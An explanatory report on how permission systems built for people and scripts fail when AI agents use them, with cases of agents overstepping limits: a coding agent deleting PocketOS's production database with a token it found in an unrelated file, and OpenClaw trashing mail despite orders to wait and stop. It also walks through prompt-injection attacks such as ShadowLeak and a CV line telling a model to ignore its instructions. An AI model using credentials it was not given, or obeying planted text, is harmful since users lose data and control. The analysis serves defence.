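# Interfaces and permissions built for people and fixed programs, now used by AI agents

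## How computer systems decide who may do what, and what they assume about the caller

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action in turn as it works toward a goal. To affect anything outside itself, it needs an interface, which may be an API (a set of calls that one program offers to others), a command shell, a web page, or an industrial protocol that carries commands to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machines. Nearly all of these interfaces, and the permission systems that guard them, are older than agents. Their designers had two kinds of caller in mind. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes these as people, who log in and make conscious decisions, and automated systems, which execute predetermined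 logic. A typical fixed program of this second kind is a deployment script, which makes a sequence of calls that a developer wrote in advance.

Agents often reach the old interfaces through adapters, which leave the systems behind them unchanged. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for these adapters that lets an agent find external tools and call them in one uniform format. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, because every application previously needed custom code to connect to a language model. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, two of its maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), count more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in a single month, up from about 90 million a year earlier. One adapter they list lets agents direct robots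 without any change to the robots' own code. MCP also relies on an existing web standard, OAuth, for authorization, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### One request, from login to effect

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses an airline's booking system as an example of giving users different permissions. A booking clerk may make and cancel reservations. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for her flights. The airline withholds that list from booking clerks so that the right level of management reviews any police request for it.

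Suppose the boarding clerk wants to print the list. She types her name and password, and the system checks the password against its records. This step, which establishes who is calling, is called authentication. Her terminal then sends each request with a credential, a secret or signed statement that the system accepts as proof of identity or permission. When she asks for the list, the system has an operation (print), an object (the list) and a principal (the person, program or agent in whose name the request arrives). In the next step, called authorization, the system looks up whether this principal may perform this operation on this object. If so, it prints the list.

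Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a wall around each object, with a guard at the door who admits visitors only if something they have matches something he knows. They wanted the guard to check every access to every object, which they called complete mediation. But this check does not consider what the access is for, and present-day systems have the same gap. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes roles and API keys as centered on identity, in that the system authenticates a principal, attaches a fixed set of permissions, and judges all later requests by those permissions.

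Administrators record permissions in several ways. An access control list belongs to an object and lists which principals may use it and how. For example, Alice may read a file and Carol may write to it. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "boarding clerk", that an administrator can assign to many people at once. Programs need accounts too, and these are called service accounts.

Programs commonly identify themselves with a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. API keys also work for anyone who holds them. In NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that a static key does not prove the caller's identity, gives broad access to a service, and is often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. An OAuth token can grant narrower access because it carries scopes, which are labels that each name a class of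 permitted operations, such as reading mail.

A capability starts from the caller's side. Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as an unforgeable ticket, which proves that whoever presents it may use the object named on it. One credential thus identifies the object and carries the permission to operate on it. With an access list these come apart: a program asks for a file by name, and the system separately looks up whether the account behind the program may have it. (A bearer token resembles a capability in that possession is enough, but a token for "mail" does not name one message.)

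Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) coined the term "ambient authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished* for permissions that a caller exercises without selecting them. Their analogy is a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if it deems the person worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program opens a file without choosing a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The paper also explains why access lists stay coarse. Somebody has to keep them current, so they list people and long-lived accounts, and hardly ever one running copy of a program started for one job. In practice, a program that a user starts can usually do whatever the user can.

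### What keeps a person or a script within bounds

Permissions usually allow more than the job requires. The boarding clerk could print her list forty times, or print it for a journalist. Mostly, things outside the computer stop her. She knows what the list is for and would hesitate over an odd request. She can work only as fast as her hands allow, and the airline can find her afterward and hold her to account.

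Some designs explicitly rely on these traits. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a *prescript* as a rule that a user must follow before getting access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. Their discussion of passwords relies on people being slow. Four letters give 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, which they wrote one might consider adequate if an attacker had to enter each guess at a terminal. At five seconds a guess, trying them all would take about 26 days of nonstop typing, while a computer trying a million a second would finish in under half a second.

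A fixed program is fast and has no judgment, so engineers trust it for other reasons. Malik and colleagues list three: identical inputs give identical outputs, reviewers can audit the source code, and engineers can test its code paths before it runs on a live system. The code can also limit a program more tightly than its account does, without anyone having to write that limit down as a policy. For example, a backup script's service account might have permission to read, write and delete anywhere in a company's storage, while the script's code only reads and writes.

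That limit disappears when an agent uses the same account. In conventional distributed systems, code fixes which component calls which. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that agents instead put their control flow together at run time, from natural-language context that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has observed. If a backup fails and the agent concludes that the disk is full, it can use the account's permission to delete.

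An agent takes steps that no reviewer has read, because the steps depend on what it finds along the way. This would be true even if the model always gave the same output for the same input. Malik and colleagues emphasize that an agent may act differently when given the same input twice, but this randomness seems to be the lesser part of the problem.

| | Person | Fixed program | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
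| Who chooses the steps | The person, while working | A developer, beforehand | The model, while running |
| Pace | Slow | Fast, through calls open to review beforehand | Fast, through calls nobody has reviewed |
| Grasp of the purpose | Usually knows why, and can hesitate | None; the developer supplied it | Infers it from a request, and may misread it |
| Instructions hidden in material it handles | Can notice them, though fraud sometimes works | Handles them as data, unless the code has a flaw | May follow them |
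| Who answers for the result | The person | Whoever wrote and approved the code | Often unclear, especially if it used someone else's credential |

Malik and colleagues report that their access system governed more than 20 agents for eight months as they worked on the network infrastructure of a large cloud provider. The agents regularly tried to call tools outside their declared scope because the models had hallucinated abilities. The system detected 47 attempts to gain higher privileges, blocked all of them, and recorded no unauthorized change. The lack of unauthorized changes is weak evidence of how agents behave with wider permissions, because these agents could not write to the core platform or to network devices. When a change there was necessary, they passed the job to a fixed workflow that people had reviewed and tested.

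Experts disagree about how new these problems are. Malik and colleagues call for a fundamental rethinking of access control, while Fisher and Galluzzo argue that many of the difficulties have troubled identity management for decades and that existing standards are the foundation to build on. But both want narrow permissions tied to an identifiable agent. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research scored permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all AI security priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that could profit from that recommendation.

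### Least privilege

The standard advice for keeping permissions narrow also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and user should hold only the permissions the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The military's "need to know" rule is their example from outside computing.

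To apply the principle of least privilege, an administrator has to know what access a job requires. A fixed program's code shows this, but an agent's actions may not yet be decided when the administrator sets its permissions. Booth and colleagues put the problem to the public as an open question, asking how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

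Zhou and Zhang give an example. A user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a particular recipient. The assistant can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which means disclosing them to another company. Either route finishes the task, but each needs different permissions. The smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on a plan that the agent makes only after it has started. An administrator who grants enough for every plausible route gives the agent more than any one route needs, but if the grant covers only one route, the agent gets stuck when that route fails.

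Even permissions that fit a task perfectly would leave room for error. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access control system for agents, notes that such a system can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but cannot ensure that the agent performs the correct action. For example, an agent allowed to delete a calendar entry as part of its job can still delete the wrong one.

### The confused deputy

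Least privilege concerns how many permissions a program holds. A separate problem arises when those permissions come from more than one source. Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story he called nearly true, set at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory named SYSX. Any customer could run it, and could name a file to receive debugging output.
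2. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file, (SYSX)STAT. For this they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL.
4. A customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for debugging output.
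5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found the license and agreed. Debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had stolen a password, and every check had followed its rules. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use those. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL specifically, but other files were sensitive too. The code that wrote the output was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the license.

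Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sets of permissions, one from the customer who ran it and one from the license, with no way to specify which set a particular write should use. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program that legitimately has it to use it on their behalf. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two sets, but some applications soon needed more than two.

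Hardy came to prefer capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to that file by typing its name.

### How text can steer an agent

A stranger can mislead an agent with a sentence, much as a customer misled Hardy's compiler with a file name. Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

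His title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web form and the database executes them. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. A model receives the user's request and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training and markers around untrusted text make attacks harder, but he doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate the vulnerability, and he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

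*Who's Driving?*, a talk by Inckot, an engineer whose company sells access controls for agents, describes a user asking an agent to summarize recent messages. The agent's token lets it both read and send mail. If a message from a stranger tells the agent to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, and the agent complies, the mail service receives a valid token and a permitted operation. The stranger has no access to the mailbox, just as Tymshare's customer had none to the billing file, but in both cases a program with broader permissions carries out the operation.

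Hardy's remedy only partly works for agents. Capabilities would have worked for the compiler because one line of its code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so each could use its own capability. An agent that mistakes a stranger's sentence for its user's wish will pick the capability that fits the stranger's purpose. A capability that covers only certain recipients would still limit the damage, though it would not prevent the confusion. Zhou and Zhang state the rule that a sound system would have to enforce: information from a document may inform an agent's decision, but it does not gain authority merely by entering the agent's context.

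### Unprompted errors and outside steering

An agent can therefore do harm within its permissions either on its own or because someone has steered it, and the difference matters when choosing a defense. NIST describes the first kind of failure, in which an agent with broad access tries several paths to a goal and may take an unexpected one that ends in the deletion of an entire dataset or codebase. A model that understands its task better helps prevent this, but a filter for malicious text doesn't, because there is no malicious text to catch.

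A low average error rate offers little reassurance against steering, because the attacker picks the action and can rephrase the text until it works. David C recommends assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and constraining those tools with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgment.

In May 2026 security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents. The announcement from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists accountability gaps among the risks. The guidance includes a confused-deputy scenario, in which an agent is tricked into misusing its authority. According to TechInformed's summary, the action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit log may look legitimate.

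If an agent uses its user's own password or session, the system cannot distinguish the agent from the user, and the log shows only the user's name. This is called impersonation. Under delegation, the agent acts for the user under its own name, so an investigator can see which of them made a call. To learn whether a stranger's message prompted the call, the investigator also needs a record of what the agent had read.

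## A cloud API: the PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one those firms worked from. Railway, a cloud company that rents out servers and storage, hosted the database. The agent used a valid credential. Neither company's account of the incident mentions any hostile text, so the deletion appears to have been an unprompted error.

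### What happened

PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it encountered what Crane calls a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk on which a service keeps its data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

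The agent needed a credential for the deletion, so it searched for one and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains (the company's own web addresses) with Railway's command-line tool. The agent sent the token in a single web request with the operation `volumeDelete` and the ID of one volume. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, along with the production database. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

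The volume's backups disappeared at the same time. Crane blamed Railway for storing them in the volume they were supposed to protect. The newest other copy he could find was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

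On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined during those months had no accounts in the restored database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

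Press reports such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it refers to the wait for an answer from Railway. His customers were already working again with the old data when he wrote the post, so the complete outage may have been shorter than 30 hours, although the gap in the records lasted longer. Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists significant data loss but does not mention the recovery.

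Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the backups only looked unavailable, because deleting the volume had also hidden them from the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used, but PocketOS could not reach either one itself and had to wait for Railway.

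### Why the request went through

Abdelwahab describes the API's contract in three steps: the caller authenticates, the caller calls a mutation (an operation that changes something), and the mutation runs. Deployment scripts and the automated pipelines that test and release code rely on this sequence. A script that deletes a volume and then creates a new one needs the deletion to finish before the creation begins, and no one is present to answer a question. The request Railway's server received from the agent looked the same as one from such a script.

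When a person deleted a volume from the dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link that cancelled the deletion. The dashboard runs on the same API that customers call directly, according to Railway's *Public API*, but the delay applied only to the route that the dashboard used. Railway confirmed this after the incident in a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Railway had evidently expected that people might delete a volume by mistake in the dashboard, but assumed that anyone who wrote an API call intended the result.

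That trust had already led to the loss of a customer's database on April 13, eleven days earlier. The customer, posting as antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that two volumes were attached at the same location, which kept the database from starting. The customer called `volumeDelete` to remove one but picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore knew about the gap before an agent deleted the PocketOS database, and the gap also affected callers who weren't agents.

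Abdelwahab writes that the agent skipped Railway's protections by calling a "legacy endpoint". This description is generous to Railway, because the agent used the call as Railway documented it. In mid-April, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still listed the deletion call among its ordinary examples, with a warning that deletion was permanent.

The request also did not indicate that the volume was in production. Railway's API distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, such as staging or production. The deletion call takes the volume's ID but no environment, so nothing in the call would alert a developer or an agent that had confused two long IDs. The dashboard, by contrast, shows the volume on the card of the service that uses it.

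### Tokens on disk

PocketOS had not given the agent that token for its task. The agent could use the token because it could read the file. A bearer token like this one works until its owner deletes it or the provider cancels it. Railway canceled every user's tokens on October 21, 2026, after an unrelated attack described in *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026).

Stray tokens were a known hazard long before agents, but people usually worried that someone would steal them. A deployment script on the same machine would never have opened the file that held this token, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle may search for a way around it and find a token in a neighboring file. An administrator who wants to know what an agent can do therefore has to count every credential the agent can read, including those it was not deliberately given. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Hugging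 Face Incident Technical Report* disclosed that the company's agents had used third parties' exposed credentials during an internal evaluation.

How much damage a found token can do depends on how much access it gives. Railway offers four kinds of access. An account token, the kind in PocketOS's file, allows anything its owner can do. A workspace token covers one workspace, typically a team's shared area, and Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat it as administrator access. A project token works only in a single environment of a single project. Fourth, OAuth lets a user give an outside application access to chosen workspaces or projects. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, the application gets the access of a viewer, a member or an administrator there, and never more than the user has.

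| Kind of access | What it covers | The same request under it |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every workspace and project its owner can use | Deleted the production volume, and could have deleted any other volume the owner controlled |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Same result, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Should fail with a token for staging; could succeed with a token for production |
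| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user picks, at a chosen level | Should fail if the user left out the production project; otherwise depends on the level |

OAuth is weaker than the project token in one respect, because the user approves access to whole projects, and one project can contain both staging and production. If PocketOS kept both in one project, approving that project for staging work would also have given the agent access to production, unless the chosen access level or a separate restriction on the environment blocked it.

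### Who made the token too broad

Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", with full control. When he created a token for domain changes, the screen showed no warning that it could also delete databases. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed, but concedes that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

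Crane is wrong about environments and resources. Pascal's support thread, *API key with restricted scope*, shows that project tokens had existed for about two years. It also shows that they were easy to miss, because until pascal submitted a correction, Railway's documentation left out a setting the tokens needed. Crane is right about operations, since none of the four kinds of token, as Railway documents them, lets a customer permit changes to domains and nothing else.

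This also weakens Railway's reply. Custom domains usually point to a live service, so a project token for Crane's purpose would probably have had to cover production. Railway documents no limit on what such a token can do inside its environment. If the token can delete volumes, the agent could have found it in the same file and deleted the same database. The "right scope" would then have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but not production.

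Other customers also had broad tokens. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a support thread from some months before the incident, a user could not get the command-line tool to accept a token in an automated job. The accepted solution was to use an account token. Crane's token was also for command-line work, so his choice was not strange.

PocketOS did leave the token in a file that its agent could read. Crane says the company would never have stored it there had it known what the token could do. One commenter in sungkhum's thread thought that anyone who kept production keys out of random files would be fine. That is sound advice, but it only works if developers remember every file where they saved a key. Railway seems mostly responsible for the token's broad permissions, because it made the broadest kind of token the easiest to create and offered none that fit the job.

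### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume, and had broken every principle it had been given.

A language model generated this text after the event, when the conversation already contained the request, its result, the rules for the agent and a user who wanted an explanation. A model can write a fluent admission from those materials even if a guess about staging had nothing to do with the deletion. A record of what the agent read and wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include one. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" is also an inference from what the agent did.

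Parts of the agent's answer can still point an investigator to facts that can be checked without relying on the agent. For example, Railway's records would show whether staging and production shared the volume. The API treats volumes and instances as separate things, so the two environments could have shared one, though neither company has confirmed it.

The answer also quotes a rule from the agent's instructions, which forbade destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command. Most engineers would see that the rule's purpose covers deleting a database, but the model had to interpret the rule to reach that conclusion. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are advisory and that enforcement has to be in the API and the token system. He also blames Cursor because it advertised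 guardrails against destructive actions. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had responded publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

### Railway's repairs

Railway first changed the deletion call so that deleting a volume through the API now starts the same 48-hour delay as deleting it in the dashboard (*Changelog #0288*). In this process, called soft deletion, the server marks the volume for removal and keeps the data until the delay ends.

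Soft deletion would not have stopped the agent. The token would still have been valid, and the service would still have gone down, because a volume is frozen during the waiting period, as Railway's support bot explained in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. But someone at PocketOS could have used the emailed link to restore the database on Friday, without having to rebuild any bookings. The safeguard also works without Railway knowing whether the caller is an agent or what it is trying to do. Even staff cannot shorten the waiting period, as a customer who asked for faster removal learned in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), so an agent could not get it shortened by asking.

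An undo helps only if a person learns in time that there is something to undo. In July 2026, prabhuthedev03 (2026) reported in *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window* that they had accidentally deleted a production volume and had not received the email about 15 minutes later. The API's reply can also mislead the caller. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon deleted an unwanted volume, got a message that the deletion had succeeded, and still saw the volume listed. The customer thought this was a bug and tried five times in all. The message didn't mention the 48-hour window. An agent chooses its next step based on such messages, so it could easily make the same mistake and look for another way to delete the data.

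An agent could also destroy the data without deleting the volume. Wiping a volume empties it but leaves it in place, and a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, offered the grace period only for deletion. An agent with the database's own password could also erase the tables from inside the database, where the delay on `volumeDelete` would not apply.

Railway's second repair was to delay deleting the backups as well as the volume. This wouldn't have prevented the deletion either, but Crane could have seen that his backups still existed. Customers had raised the problem before. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried about wiping production by mistake and finding the backups gone too. In December 2026 Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* tells customers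 that if they lose a volume or a project, only copies they have exported themselves will survive. It suggests sending these to a separate storage area at Railway or to another provider. Another provider is safer because an account token gives access to everything its owner has at Railway, but only if the key to the second store isn't kept where an agent could find it along with the token.

Abdelwahab responded to the problem of broad tokens by promising to revisit how customers create them. Railway's documentation now lists the token types and their purposes, and Railway instructs agents to choose the narrowest type that does the job. A clearer choice could have prevented the deletion if Crane had then chosen a token that could not touch the production volume, but Railway still documents no such token for work on production domains. The gap also affects control over spending. In August 2026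 shifting-void, in *Prevent agents from modifying spending limits in the CLI*, asked for a way to let a coding agent use Railway without letting it raise the account's spending limit, and Railway put the request under review.

Abdelwahab also wants agents to use the interfaces that Railway built for them. Its MCP server offers a fixed set of tools, and the user logs in through a browser and picks the projects, so no long-lived token has to be stored on disk. He claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) had announced the server a week before the incident, but it did not protect PocketOS. A restricted interface limits an agent only if the agent cannot use an unrestricted one, and this agent had a shell and a token, so it could send its request directly.

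Railway's command-line tool also prompts for confirmation before deleting a volume, although a caller can turn the prompt off. The tool now blocks the deletion of files inside a volume when an AI agent runs the command. The agent in April did not use the tool, so neither check would have applied.

Credentials are also still stored on the developer's disk. Railway advises coding agents on a user's machine to use its command-line tool, which saves a session on that machine when the user logs in. Railway's example of a finished setup ends with the agent reporting that it is "signed in as you".

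## OAuth scopes: an agent with access to a mailbox

Mail assistants usually get their access through OAuth, which lets an account's owner allow an outside application to use part of the account without sharing the password. When OAuth 2.0 came out in 2012, those applications were almost always fixed programs. Agents now use OAuth too. In 2025, security researchers showed that a stranger could get an agent to leak a mailbox's contents, and in February 2026 another agent trashed hundreds of a Meta researcher's emails.

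### The grant, step by step

Suppose a user connects a mail assistant to her Gmail account.

1. She clicks "Connect Gmail" in the assistant. The assistant sends her browser to Google with a request that contains its own registered ID, the scopes it wants, and the web address to which Google should send her back.
2. Google asks her to log in and shows her a consent screen. The screen names the assistant and describes each scope in a line such as "Send email on your behalf". She types her password only on Google's page, so the assistant never receives it.
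3. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the assistant with a code that works once and soon expires.
4. The assistant sends this code to Google directly, with proof that it is the application that made the request, and Google returns an access token. The extra step is there because the code passes through the browser, where it could leak into a history or a log. A thief could not use it without the proof.
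5. The assistant attaches the access token to every call it makes to Gmail. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.
6. The access token expires after about an hour. If the assistant asked to work while the user is away, Google also gave it a refresh token in step 4. The assistant can exchange this for new access tokens without asking her again, often for as long as she leaves the connection in place.

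### What the grant assumes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a draft for the body that maintains the OAuth standard, that OAuth mainly assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed set of scopes in advance. With a refresh token, the user has to be present only once. That was tolerable for a fixed program, because a tool that files newsletters while she is away does what it did on the day she approved it. An agent works out what to do each time it runs, and it may start without her. OpenAI's help pages describe ChatGPT tasks that run whenever a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account, with optional conditions on the sender or subject. A stranger can therefore start the agent by sending a message that meets the conditions, and that message can supply some of what the agent reads.

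The consent screen also depends on somebody knowing what the client will do. Google reviews applications that request access to mail, and a company that stores such mail on its servers may have to pass a security assessment. A reviewer can find out how the company protects the mail but cannot list everything its agent might do with it. In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) likewise point out that verifying an agent's identity through credentials does not guarantee how it will behave.

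Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single hop well, from the client to the service, but has no adequate way to follow permissions along a chain of agents. For example, Gmail checks the assistant's calls to Gmail. If the assistant then passes a message to a second agent, or puts the message's text into a request to another website, Gmail is not involved.

Finally, OAuth assumes that a scope describes the intended use well enough. Gmail's own scopes are a good test of this.

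### Two tasks that pass the same check

Google's list of Gmail scopes has more than a dozen entries. These five matter most for a mail assistant:

| Scope | Read messages | Send | Move to trash | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Headers and labels only | No | No | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | Yes | No | No |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
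| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to the technology site Notebookcheck, ChatGPT's Gmail connection now requests the `gmail.modify` scope. Suppose an agent has this scope. In a case similar to Inckot's example, the user asks for a summary of the week's mail, and a stranger's message gets the agent to send a confidential document to an outside address.

Gmail has received a search, some reads and one send, and it allows every call because `gmail.modify` covers them all. No scope on Google's list limits access by recipient, sender or date range, so even a careful developer could not request permission to read only this week's mail and send it only to the user.

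With `gmail.readonly`, the agent could still write the summary, and its attempt to send would fail. But people who want an assistant to summarize their mail often also want it to answer some messages, which requires permission to send.

Google puts `gmail.send` in its "sensitive" class and `gmail.readonly`, and even `gmail.metadata`, in the stricter "restricted" class. That order makes sense if the main danger is the older one of a company collecting people's mail. An agent application that asks for both reading and sending is riskier than either scope's rating suggests, because it can take in a stranger's text and send private text out.

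### Why the token leaves out the task

When the user clicks "Allow", Google ties the grant to her account, the client and a list of scopes, but not to her reason for clicking. Chen and colleagues observe that OAuth implicitly relies on the user's short-term memory for that context. But an agent can get a new task every day under the same grant, and Gmail has no record of the task to check the agent's calls against.

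The agent could instead ask for each permission when it needs it, but by then the user may have forgotten what it is for. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. By Tuesday afternoon it has found a park and asks for permission to book the spot and add an event to her calendar. The consent screen lists two scopes and does not mention a picnic. Alice can grant or deny the request, but she cannot ask which park it is or whether there is a fee, and she cannot tell whether the request is a phishing attempt. Structured authorization requests, which spell out details such as an amount, and tokens that name both the user and the agent would provide some of the missing information.

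### The OpenClaw deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to look at another inbox too and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell ...".

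Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's February 23 posts, with a description of her screenshot. The agent was running commands in a mail program called gog. According to a comment in one command, its purpose was to trash everything in the inbox older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. Yue was following on her phone, and at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

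Some people, including the researcher Kate Crawford, have said that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox (Crawford is quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds of emails. If the agent only moved them to the trash, as the comment suggests, Yue could have restored them, because Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

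Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened text left out her instruction to wait.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because a missing instruction to wait doesn't by itself explain why the agent deleted anything. Yue had also tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, and she wrote that she might have missed something. Her account mentions no hostile message, so the agent seems to have made the error unprompted, as at PocketOS.

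Her order to wait and her orders to stop existed only as text in the chat. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone, so the model probably had to interpret them.

Gmail accepted the commands because gog had a valid OAuth grant. *gogcli* (2026), the documentation for the version of gog released that January, lists full access as the default for Gmail, though a read-only option existed. It also advertises that users can "authenticate once, use indefinitely", which is possible because gog stores a refresh token. Yue must have granted either `gmail.modify` or full access, because a program needs one of them to move mail to the trash, but it is not known which.

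### ShadowLeak

On September 18, 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced that an outsider could steal data from a ChatGPT user's mailbox by sending the user an email. The flaw, which Radware's researchers called ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and any mailbox the user has connected, then writes a report.

The attacker's email contained instructions that a person would not notice but the model would read. Nothing happened until the user asked Deep Research for a report on her inbox. The agent then read the attacker's email, followed the instructions, collected personal details from other messages, and included them in a request to a website the attacker controlled. The user never had to open the email. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer would have seen no trace of the request on its own network.

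OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) discusses what appears to be the same email and reports that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user prompt. Radware had seen no sign that criminals were using the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 18, 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked it as resolved on September 3. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, one of OpenAI's measures against such leaks was to make ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as received, so that it could not add private data to them. A Radware researcher reported a new variant of the flaw in September, which OpenAI fixed in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

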